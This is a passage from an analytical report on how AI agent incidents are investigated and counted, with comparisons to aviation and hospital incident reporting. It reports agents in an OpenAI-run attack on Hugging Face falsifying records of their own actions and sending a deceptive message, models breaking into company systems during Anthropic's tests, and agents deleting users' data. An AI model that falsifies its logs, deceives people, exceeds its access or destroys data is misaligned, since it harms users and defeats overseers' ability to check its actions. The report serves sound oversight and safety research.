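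Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, gives it as 7 to 13 July. The shorter period describes the evidence better, since nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

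The agreement covered seven questions, including ones about the models involved, their instructions, their reasoning and any attempts at concealment. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also left out three topics that METR had recommended in an earlier post about such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it.

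Because of these limits, METR's report is much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of what the company did. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreement. The two reports disagree on at least one detail. METR says an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, whereas OpenAI says it found fourteen. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall account, but it shows that nobody had reconciled the two reports.

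METR's private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. Paraphrases are weaker evidence in a dispute about motive because outsiders cannot judge the original wording. However, METR marked the paraphrases and chose the excerpts itself. It also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

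METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It used them for the analysis, so they offered little personal incentive, but they did make the work dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI also raised METR's limit on how much text the models could process per minute, from 40 million tokens (short chunks of text) to 400 million.

On its first visit, METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. METR suspected that the set was incomplete, so it tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated this test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had earlier said that a fuller set would take too long to assemble, but it now invited the investigators back and provided one. The final set of about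 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

METR did not learn until its third visit, which also enlarged the sample, that agents had successfully falsified some entries in the records of their own actions. It found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were obvious small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A report written after the planned two days would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have omitted the falsified entries. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the extra time, since it could have held METR to the original two days.

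The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's deceptive message to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive.

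METR acknowledges that Sol may have described the attacking agents too charitably, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its own analysts. This particularly weakens the finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people. METR says that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, and that it checked what it could by hand. A model from a different developer might have caught some of the errors, but using one would presumably have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

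OpenAI gave feedback on several drafts of METR's report, and METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says it relies on good working relationships with companies and was conscious that the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

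METR does not say which passages these judgements affected. They probably affected its counts of agents and messages less than its emphasis and its praise of OpenAI as "very forthcoming". The pressure evidently did not suppress everything unfavourable to the company, since the report includes a motive that differs from OpenAI's original explanation and the finding that no agent in METR's data tried to alert a human.

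METR's main defence is that there might otherwise have been no outside inquiry. Unlike a government accident investigator, it had no legal power to demand records, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI only eight days after the company's first disclosure. METR regards the result as a precedent for other companies, but a company that follows it could still prevent outsiders from examining its own conduct. OpenAI is the only source for the public account of the 27 June alert and the decision to let the run continue.

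## What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Few agent incidents get an outside inquiry like METR's. Most of those that become public are recorded in databases, where researchers can search, compare and count them. Each database has its own rules for what counts as one incident.

### How the databases collect and label cases

Contributors send links to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether each event fits the definition and writes the entry. Mengesha and colleagues, who include people behind this database and the MIT tracker described below, report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors pass on stories they happen to read. The database had over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).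 By 28 November 2026, its incident numbers had passed 1,800.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and write a title, summary and labels from three of the articles. Another model call compares the event with the ten most similar entries and determines whether to merge them. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

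On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from entries in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Recent ones include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Norway's limits on new data centres. Another, the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), covers a security vendor's warning that companies are adopting agents too quickly. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, hazards made up 5,312 of 14,530 entries. The OECD calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor".

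AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human editors and public sources. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute about a system can qualify. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the databases' categories and found that neither AIAAIC nor the OECD explicitly records how an agent failed. The AI Incident Database records this only in part, through optional labels.

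The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its records from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label their severity, cause and type of risk. It therefore has the same gaps as the database, and finding a trend in both does not independently confirm it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of those labels. Two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. MIT defends automatic labelling by arguing that good models agree with the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. This was true in the pilot, but it is a weak standard because the experts agreed so little. When labelling risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did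 worse than chance. The researchers then improved the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents. They plan a larger study that holds some incidents back for testing.

Heavy press coverage can make an entry look better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, has 16 linked reports. Two are Anthropic's own posts. Most of the other 14 are news stories that retell Anthropic's announcement, so they add little independent evidence.

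### One disclosure, several counts

Anthropic's test break-ins show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Who counted | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Runs with unauthorised access | 6 |
| Anthropic, July | Incidents | 3 |
| Anthropic, September | Runs with unauthorised access | 7 |
| Anthropic, September | Incidents | 4 |
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers | 4 |
| OECD | Entries | At least 2 |

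*Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers all three July incidents. The monitor created a second entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, about a month later, when Anthropic announced changes to its security. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Both entries concern the same break-ins, but one lists harm to human or fundamental rights and the other lists economic or property harm.

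Human editors are not fully consistent either. The AI Incident Database gave each of Anthropic's three July incidents its own number. Its *AI agent systems* page, which collects cases involving agents, uses a single number for a report that Google's Gemini had accessed three companies' protected systems during a cybersecurity test. The Google entry has only one linked report, so the editor may have had too little detail to separate the events. A researcher who counted incident numbers would still record three incidents for Anthropic and one for Google.

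The database's dates can also mislead. It dates all three of Anthropic's July incidents to 30 July, the day of the announcement, because Anthropic had not said when each one took place. The editor explains this in a note, but a chart of incidents by month would not show the note. According to PyPI's log, the malicious Python package was available on 18 July for at most 18 minutes, whereas the database entry gives about an hour.

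Duplicates can distort a trend too. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show any trend.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that a database is probably a reasonable lower bound even if it counts some incidents twice. This argument holds for their own example, mishandled conversations, which they estimate in the millions. It is weaker for rare and newsworthy events. If agents broke into ten companies in a year and journalists wrote about each case for months, a monitor with a four-day window could easily list more than ten break-ins.

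### Whose failures get counted

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. By comparison, the editor put 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

Atherton (2026), the database's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* how the Kosovo cases were collected. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton argues that the search preserved cases the international press had missed, but warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Preserving cases is a good reason to search, but searching one country's press raises the share of incidents that the database captures for that country. Our World in Data's *Global annual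 number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that totals for past years also change as editors add old cases.

A developer that publishes more about its failures has more of them counted in incident databases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about a new model's tests and behaviour, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. It is much more likely that Anthropic described more of its cases in enough detail for METR to use than that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Ranking developers by these counts would give companies another reason to publish less.

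The OECD tries to correct for growing press interest by measuring incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, even though the number of reports has risen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly tracks each theme's share of coverage. Both measures are relative to the amount of news, not the amount of AI use. If the press published thousands of extra stories about AI companies' stock prices, the incident share would fall even if agents kept failing at the same rate.

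### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to record agent failures specifically. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, source or quotation. A curator reviewed every proposed match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

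The curators admitted a record only if they could retrieve at least one supporting source and copy a sentence from it that established the event. They set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve support. These rules keep out rumours, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim. The curators rated 30 records as medium-confidence because the original source was unavailable.

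Each record has a label for causal role. In 380 records the agent acted, and in 69 the AI system was the target. In 36 a person acted on an AI system's output, a category that would presumably cover the Amazon engineer who followed bad advice drawn from an old wiki. In the remaining two records, somebody only prompted a system to produce a response.

A separate label gives the route by which the case became public:

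- **In the wild:** somebody observed a real attack or attempted attack.
- **Safety failure:** something went wrong without an attacker.
- **Responsible disclosure:** somebody reported a weakness in a product, usually so that the vendor could fix it.
- **Research demonstration:** researchers showed that a failure was possible.

The registry also records whether an incident harmed a real party. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The paper's title called the attack a "real-world exploit", but the registry lists it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Harm that counts as real in the registry can be temporary. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit deletion as real data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

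One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether two people would have chosen the same labels independently. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report no agreement score. MIT's experts did label independently, and they often disagreed about severity. Judging whether anyone was harmed is probably easier than judging severity, but it is not always clear who acted. The registry marks the causal role as debatable in 113 records. Among records where the agent acted, 33% involved real harm, but reassigning the debatable records could change that figure to anywhere from 27% to 42%.

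The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products and so benefits if agents look dangerous and existing tests look inadequate. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security firm that hosts the registry. Separating real harm from demonstrations works against Anaconda's interest, because it makes the total look less alarming. But the people who chose the sources and labels all had the same employer, and a planned corrections process independent of that employer was not yet running when they froze the data.

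The paper rules out using the registry's category counts to estimate how common each type of failure is. However, the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), suggests that researchers could use the data to test whether "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents". In a goal hijack, an attacker's instructions redirect the agent. The website does warn elsewhere that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

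### Why 38% is not a measure of risk

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This share depends almost entirely on how each case became public, so it doesn't show how likely an agent incident is to hurt somebody.

| Route to the public record | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
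| Responsible disclosures | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall figure is an average of the four shares, weighted by the number of records in each row. Suppose security researchers had published twice as many responsible disclosures, with the same share of harm. The registry would then have 199 more records and two more cases of harm:

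(184 + 2) / (487 + 199) = 186 / 686 ≈ 27%

The harm share would fall from 38% to 27% even though agents had not become safer. If the curators had instead left out responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, the share would have risen to 179 out of 202, or 89%.

Looking at one route at a time does not solve the problem, because each route over- or underrepresents harmful incidents. Researchers usually report a weakness before anyone has exploited it, so responsible disclosures rarely involve harm. Failures without an attacker mostly become public because somebody lost something and complained. An agent that nearly deletes a database seldom makes the news, so the 95% in that row does not mean that 95% of such failures cause harm.

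### Autonomy and harm

The registry appears to show that more autonomous agents do more harm. Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, leaving out cases such as self-driving cars. Real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 8% of those where a person had to approve important actions. The share was 24% for semi-autonomous agents, such as Replit's, and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

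In the registry, 76 of the 83 records about assistants are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Only 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents are of these types. The low share of assistant records that involve harm could therefore mean that researchers test assistants often, not that assistants are safe.

The pattern is less consistent when comparing cases that came by the same route. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in 16 of 17 cases with semi-autonomous agents and 13 of 16 with fully autonomous ones. Among attacks in the wild, it occurred in 24 of 35 cases with semi-autonomous agents and all 17 with fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also calculated, this time from the full registry, what share of each group's cases would involve harm if all four groups had the same mix of routes. The shares were 42%, 41%,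 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous, so most of the difference disappeared. These adjusted figures are shaky too, because some depend on one or two records.

Autonomy may still cause harm, since an agent that needs no approval can delete something before anyone objects, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how often similar agents caused harm on similar tasks with and without approval. That requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong, which the registry doesn't include.

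### Dependence on a few sources

Of the same 336 records, 81 (24%) involved real harm. The security research site Embrace The Red supplied 75 records, none involving real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied about half the records but only 14 of the cases of harm, raises it to 40%.

The standard 95% confidence interval for the 24% figure is 20–29%, but it treats every record as independent. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for similarities between records from the same source, the interval widened to 15–38%. Even the wider interval covers only uncertainty within the registry and doesn't account for incidents that never became public, for the reasons set out in the six-stage model.

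### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen, however biased the collection is, so the databases are useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests that each hide an attacker's instruction in material the agent reads. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a live database without any attacker's help. Many of the registry's 92 safety failures involved no attacker. The 92 include destructive commands and posts that nobody requested. The finding suits a company that sells agent testing, but anyone can check it against InjecAgent's published design.

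Databases also help researchers notice when the same thing goes wrong in different products. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit, PocketOS and Grigorev deletions. It also includes reports that Google's Antigravity erased a user's entire drive while clearing a project's temporary files, and that Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. The OECD's monitor includes a case in which Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though the notes were recoverable. In each case an agent could delete data that somebody cared about, often while doing a minor task. A tester could check for this pattern by giving agents clean-up jobs with valuable files nearby and recording whether they check before deleting.

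The maintainers mostly defend their work on these grounds. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database argued in an article that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to stop failures from recurring. The OECD accepts that its monitor captures only a subset of incidents but calls it a useful starting point, and says it plans to add direct submissions and court rulings. Kumar and colleagues explicitly reject using their registry to rank vendors or estimate failure rates.

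The databases provide weaker evidence of why a repeated failure happens. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source does not show whether a safeguard worked, and successful safeguards are seldom reported. The field for an agent's level of access to its tools is blank in every record. The agent's written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues consider useful evidence of causes, is usually missing too. A researcher can use a database to find six similar deletions, but still needs the companies' logs to learn whether the deletions had the same cause.

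## Confidential reporting and independent investigation in aviation and hospitals

Incident databases usually lack logs and candid accounts from the people involved. Aviation authorities have spent decades learning to collect both. In the United States, pilots and other workers can report their own mistakes confidentially, and a separate government agency can demand evidence after an accident. Hospitals also ask staff to report incidents, and auditors have measured how much harm goes unreported.

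### How NASA handles a report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) notes that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same thing six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way of sharing the warning with other airlines.

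The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme the following spring and soon handed the reports to NASA. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator expected that having NASA receive the raw reports instead would protect people's anonymity and bring in more information. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

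Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. They can describe something that went wrong or a hazard that has not yet caused trouble, so the system covers near misses that would never make the news.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot files a report online or by post, with a name and contact details on a detachable strip. In the process described in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If the controller has also filed a report, they combine the two into one record. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report. The analysts code selected reports in more detail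 and add them to a public database.

The analysts are pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations.

The receipt gives the pilot limited protection from punishment. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence, but it may learn about the wrong altitude from another source and open a case. It can then still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

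- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The condition about intent can be hard to apply. Rotor & Wing International traces the usual reading to a 1982 appeals court case, in which judges held that an inadvertent act is not the result of a purposeful choice. A pilot who mishears an altitude would probably meet the condition, but one who knowingly skips a checklist probably would not.

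NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names of the people who filed them, so its promise of confidentiality applies only to events that did limited damage. Investigators with stronger powers handle the rest.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to an organisation that can fix it. In 2023 one alert concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge and move a painted X. Another led an FAA office to correct a chart. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but a single honest report can be enough to prompt a check, because the recipient of an alert can usually inspect the problem directly.

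### Why two million reports do not give a rate

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. NASA cautions users of its data that people choose whether to report, so the reports are not a random sample of events. Some groups know more about the system than others or are more willing to use it. NASA therefore treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred. It also does not verify the reports, so a record shows only what someone said happened.

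Reports can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. They fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. That reduced the amount of use in the identity given earlier for recorded incidents. The capture rate can also change. After the FAA gave air traffic controllers their own confidential programme, which forwards copies to NASA, their reports rose from about 1% of NASA's annual intake to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This increase in reporting could be mistaken for a sudden decline in air traffic control safety.

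NASA also tried to measure rates with a survey. In the early 2000s, its contractors phoned thousands of pilots and asked how often they had experienced particular events and how many hours they had flown. The survey did not depend on pilots volunteering reports, and the hours flown supplied a denominator. In 2007, NASA refused to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because it feared damaging public confidence in the airlines. It released an edited version only after the refusal caused an outcry in Congress.

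The survey was also poorly designed. An outside review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), found problems with both the sample and the questions. According to Wood's *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009), the review concluded that nobody should use the data to measure safety rates or trends. A survey of companies that use AI agents could fail for similar reasons if, for example, it asked about "errors" without defining them.

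### What accident investigators can demand

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents separately from the FAA and NASA. It establishes the facts, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not decide who is legally to blame.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage, copy records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. They alone decide how to test the evidence. An airline must preserve its recordings, maintenance records and internal memos about the accident until the NTSB releases them.

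The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates. It has roughly 400 employees to investigate about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency compensates for its small staff by inviting organisations with relevant expertise, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, to join investigations as "parties".

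Each party supplies technical staff who work under the NTSB's direction. The parties check the investigator's draft factual report for accuracy, and the NTSB then puts it in a public file. The parties can also publicly propose a cause in writing, but take no part in the NTSB's analysis or decision. The rules exclude lawyers and insurers. A company that reviews the accident itself must give the NTSB its findings, and a party that withholds information can lose its party status.

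The NTSB can also publish a company's confidential commercial information when necessary to support a key finding, normally after giving the company at least 10 days' notice. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

The party system is risky because a manufacturer facing lawsuits helps to assemble the facts. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, raised this concern in a study for the NTSB around 2000 and recommended that the agency rely more on outside experts. The safeguards depend on the NTSB having enough skilled staff to notice when a party's explanation is self-serving.

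In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX shortly after take-off. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, and Boeing said it could find no record of its factory staff opening the panel. If no record was made, a subpoena could not produce one, but investigators could still examine the panel. That June, after Boeing gave journalists details that the NTSB had not released, the agency cut off the company's access to information from the investigation.

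The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over matters in the report. Federal regulations define that report as the one containing the NTSB's determinations, including the probable cause, but courts can generally admit the investigators' separate factual reports.

Mondaq's *Federal court strikes NTSB report and expert opinion that relied on it* describes a case in which one side argued that it was using only factual findings from an NTSB report. The judge still excluded the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

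This rule lets the NTSB give its opinion about a cause without deciding a damages case. It does not make the underlying evidence secret, and victims can still obtain documents through the courts. It also does not cover a company's own statements, so a similar rule for AI would not have stopped California from citing OpenAI's blog posts. It could, however, make a company less worried about what an outside investigator might conclude.

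### Checking testimony against recorders

*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper from NASA's reporting programme, argues that accident investigators often must reconstruct a chain of causes from incomplete facts, because crew members may have died and survivors may fear the consequences of admitting a mistake. It argues that confidential reports about lesser incidents avoid these problems, since the crews survive, and that such incidents are much more common than accidents.

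Flight recorders let investigators check what survivors say. One recorder stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and another records sound in the cockpit. But investigators can use a recorder to settle a dispute only if it captured the relevant information and somebody preserved the data.

In April 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over at 39,000 feet and fell for about a minute before the pilots regained control. They denied moving the controls for the flaps and slats, movable surfaces on the wings. Most of the voice recording was blank, and the NTSB believed the captain had erased it. The data recorder stored only a few measurements, not including the flap lever's position. The NTSB blamed the crew after ruling out the mechanical failures it considered plausible, but the captain contested the finding for years. A record of the lever's position could have resolved the main disagreement.

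Modern recorders store far more, but they still have gaps. The voice recorder in the Alaska Airlines case kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone saved the audio.

### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

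Boeing first designed its MCAS software for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but during development extended it to lower speeds and gave it more power to move the tail. In a settlement with the US Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its training report, and MCAS was also missing from airlines' manuals and courses. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

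In 2017, Boeing engineers found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most 737 MAX planes. Boeing judged that this did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later update, and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

NASA's reporting system could do little about this. A pilot whose plane suddenly pitched down could have described what happened, but could not have named software that the manual did not mention. In the terms used earlier for incident databases, the event might have been detected but not attributed. After the first plane had crashed and Boeing had told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, an American captain filed a report with NASA calling the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".

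The Lion Air plane also had a near miss the day before it crashed, when a different crew flew it with the same faulty sensor. A stall warning shook the control column for most of that flight, and the pilots stopped MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned wrong speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but left out the stall warning and the fact that they had switched off the motor. Engineers worked on the listed faults and returned the plane to service.

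Indonesian investigators could correct the log because the recovered data recorder covered both flights. Their final report listed the incomplete entry among the factors that contributed to the crash. As in the 1974 case, a crew had survived the problem and told its own airline, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

The recorder also helped investigators publish most of the sequence of events within a month, but the planes kept flying. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency decided that warning pilots was enough while Boeing rewrote the software, and the Ethiopian plane crashed three months later. Better reporting alone would not have corrected that judgement.

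Investigators disagreed about causes even when they had good data. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the NTSB takes part when the plane was made in the United States. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults that began in production. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and complained that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Both agencies were independent of the companies, but neither was entirely removed from national interests, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is American. They still agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to false readings.

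Investigators relied largely on Boeing's internal messages to learn what the company had concealed from the FAA. Boeing gave some of them to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until that October. Flight data could show what MCAS did, but not who at Boeing had known about it. Similarly, an AI developer's transcripts may show that an agent evaded its controls without showing whether managers had been warned.

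### How much harm hospitals record

Hospitals provide measurements of the capture rate, which are still missing for AI agents. These measurements come from finding harmful events without relying on staff reports, then checking how many the hospitals had recorded.

David Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three methods of detecting harm to 795 patients at three large American hospitals that already had substantial safety programmes. In the most thorough, the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers search patient records for clues such as an antidote to a drug overdose, then investigate whether care had harmed the patient. They found 354 harmful events. Automated screening of billing codes found 35. Hospital staff had voluntarily reported four, about 1% of the 393 events found in total.

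*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) is a larger study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It began with a random sample of 780 patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of trouble, and doctors reviewed the suspicious cases. They identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether the hospital's incident reporting systems had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

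Severity made little difference to reporting. Staff reported only two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. Visibility mattered more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Some hospital administrators worried that this bias directs money towards sudden, obvious accidents and away from slower problems such as blood clots. The bias resembles the one in the earlier invented example of wiped databases and merged customer accounts, except that here the researchers had counted the unreported cases.

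Administrators explained why staff had not reported the other 253 events:

| Explanation | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this kind of event but did not this time | 25% |
| No obvious error caused the harm | 12% |
| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was small or staff had remedied it | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's compulsory list | 9% |
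| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No specific reason given | 2% |

Most of these reasons concern what staff thought counted as harm. For the 25% in the top row, administrators suspected that staff had too little time or that they assumed a colleague would report the event. Fear of punishment does not appear in the table, but administrators gave these explanations about two years later, and they may not have known that their staff were afraid or may not have wanted to say so.

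The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events they replied about, and that another 16% were unclear. Hospitals had definitely captured the other 94 events, or 35%. For nearly half of the missed events, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

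| Study | Patients | Harmful events compared | Captured by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues, 2011 | 795 | 393 | 4 (1%) |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 780 | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| HHS OIG's follow-up, 2025 | 770 | 266 | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |

The rise from 14% to at least 35% probably overstates the improvement in staff reporting, because the later figure covers "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", not only staff reports. Hospitals most often caught the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Actively looking for harm may work better than waiting for someone to report it.

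These capture rates could be too low, because hospitals may have lost old incident reports or been reluctant to hand them over. They could also be too high, because reviewers could not find injuries that staff never wrote in patients' records.

Compulsory reporting to outside authorities caught even less. In the 2008 sample, state rules required hospitals to report 35 of the 293 events, and they reported three. According to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, the inspector general concluded that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the events rather than neglected to report known ones.

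The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), gives less support to that charitable explanation. It looked only at the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, but they reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to deaths. Some hospitals had misread the rules, including one that wrongly believed a patient had arrived with an infection. Others could not say whether they had reported the event, and the inspector general counted those answers as failures to report.

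The numbers are small, but they suggest that a legal duty to report AI incidents would miss even some failures that companies knew about, because companies might decide that those failures did not meet the definition of an incident.

### What carries over to AI agents

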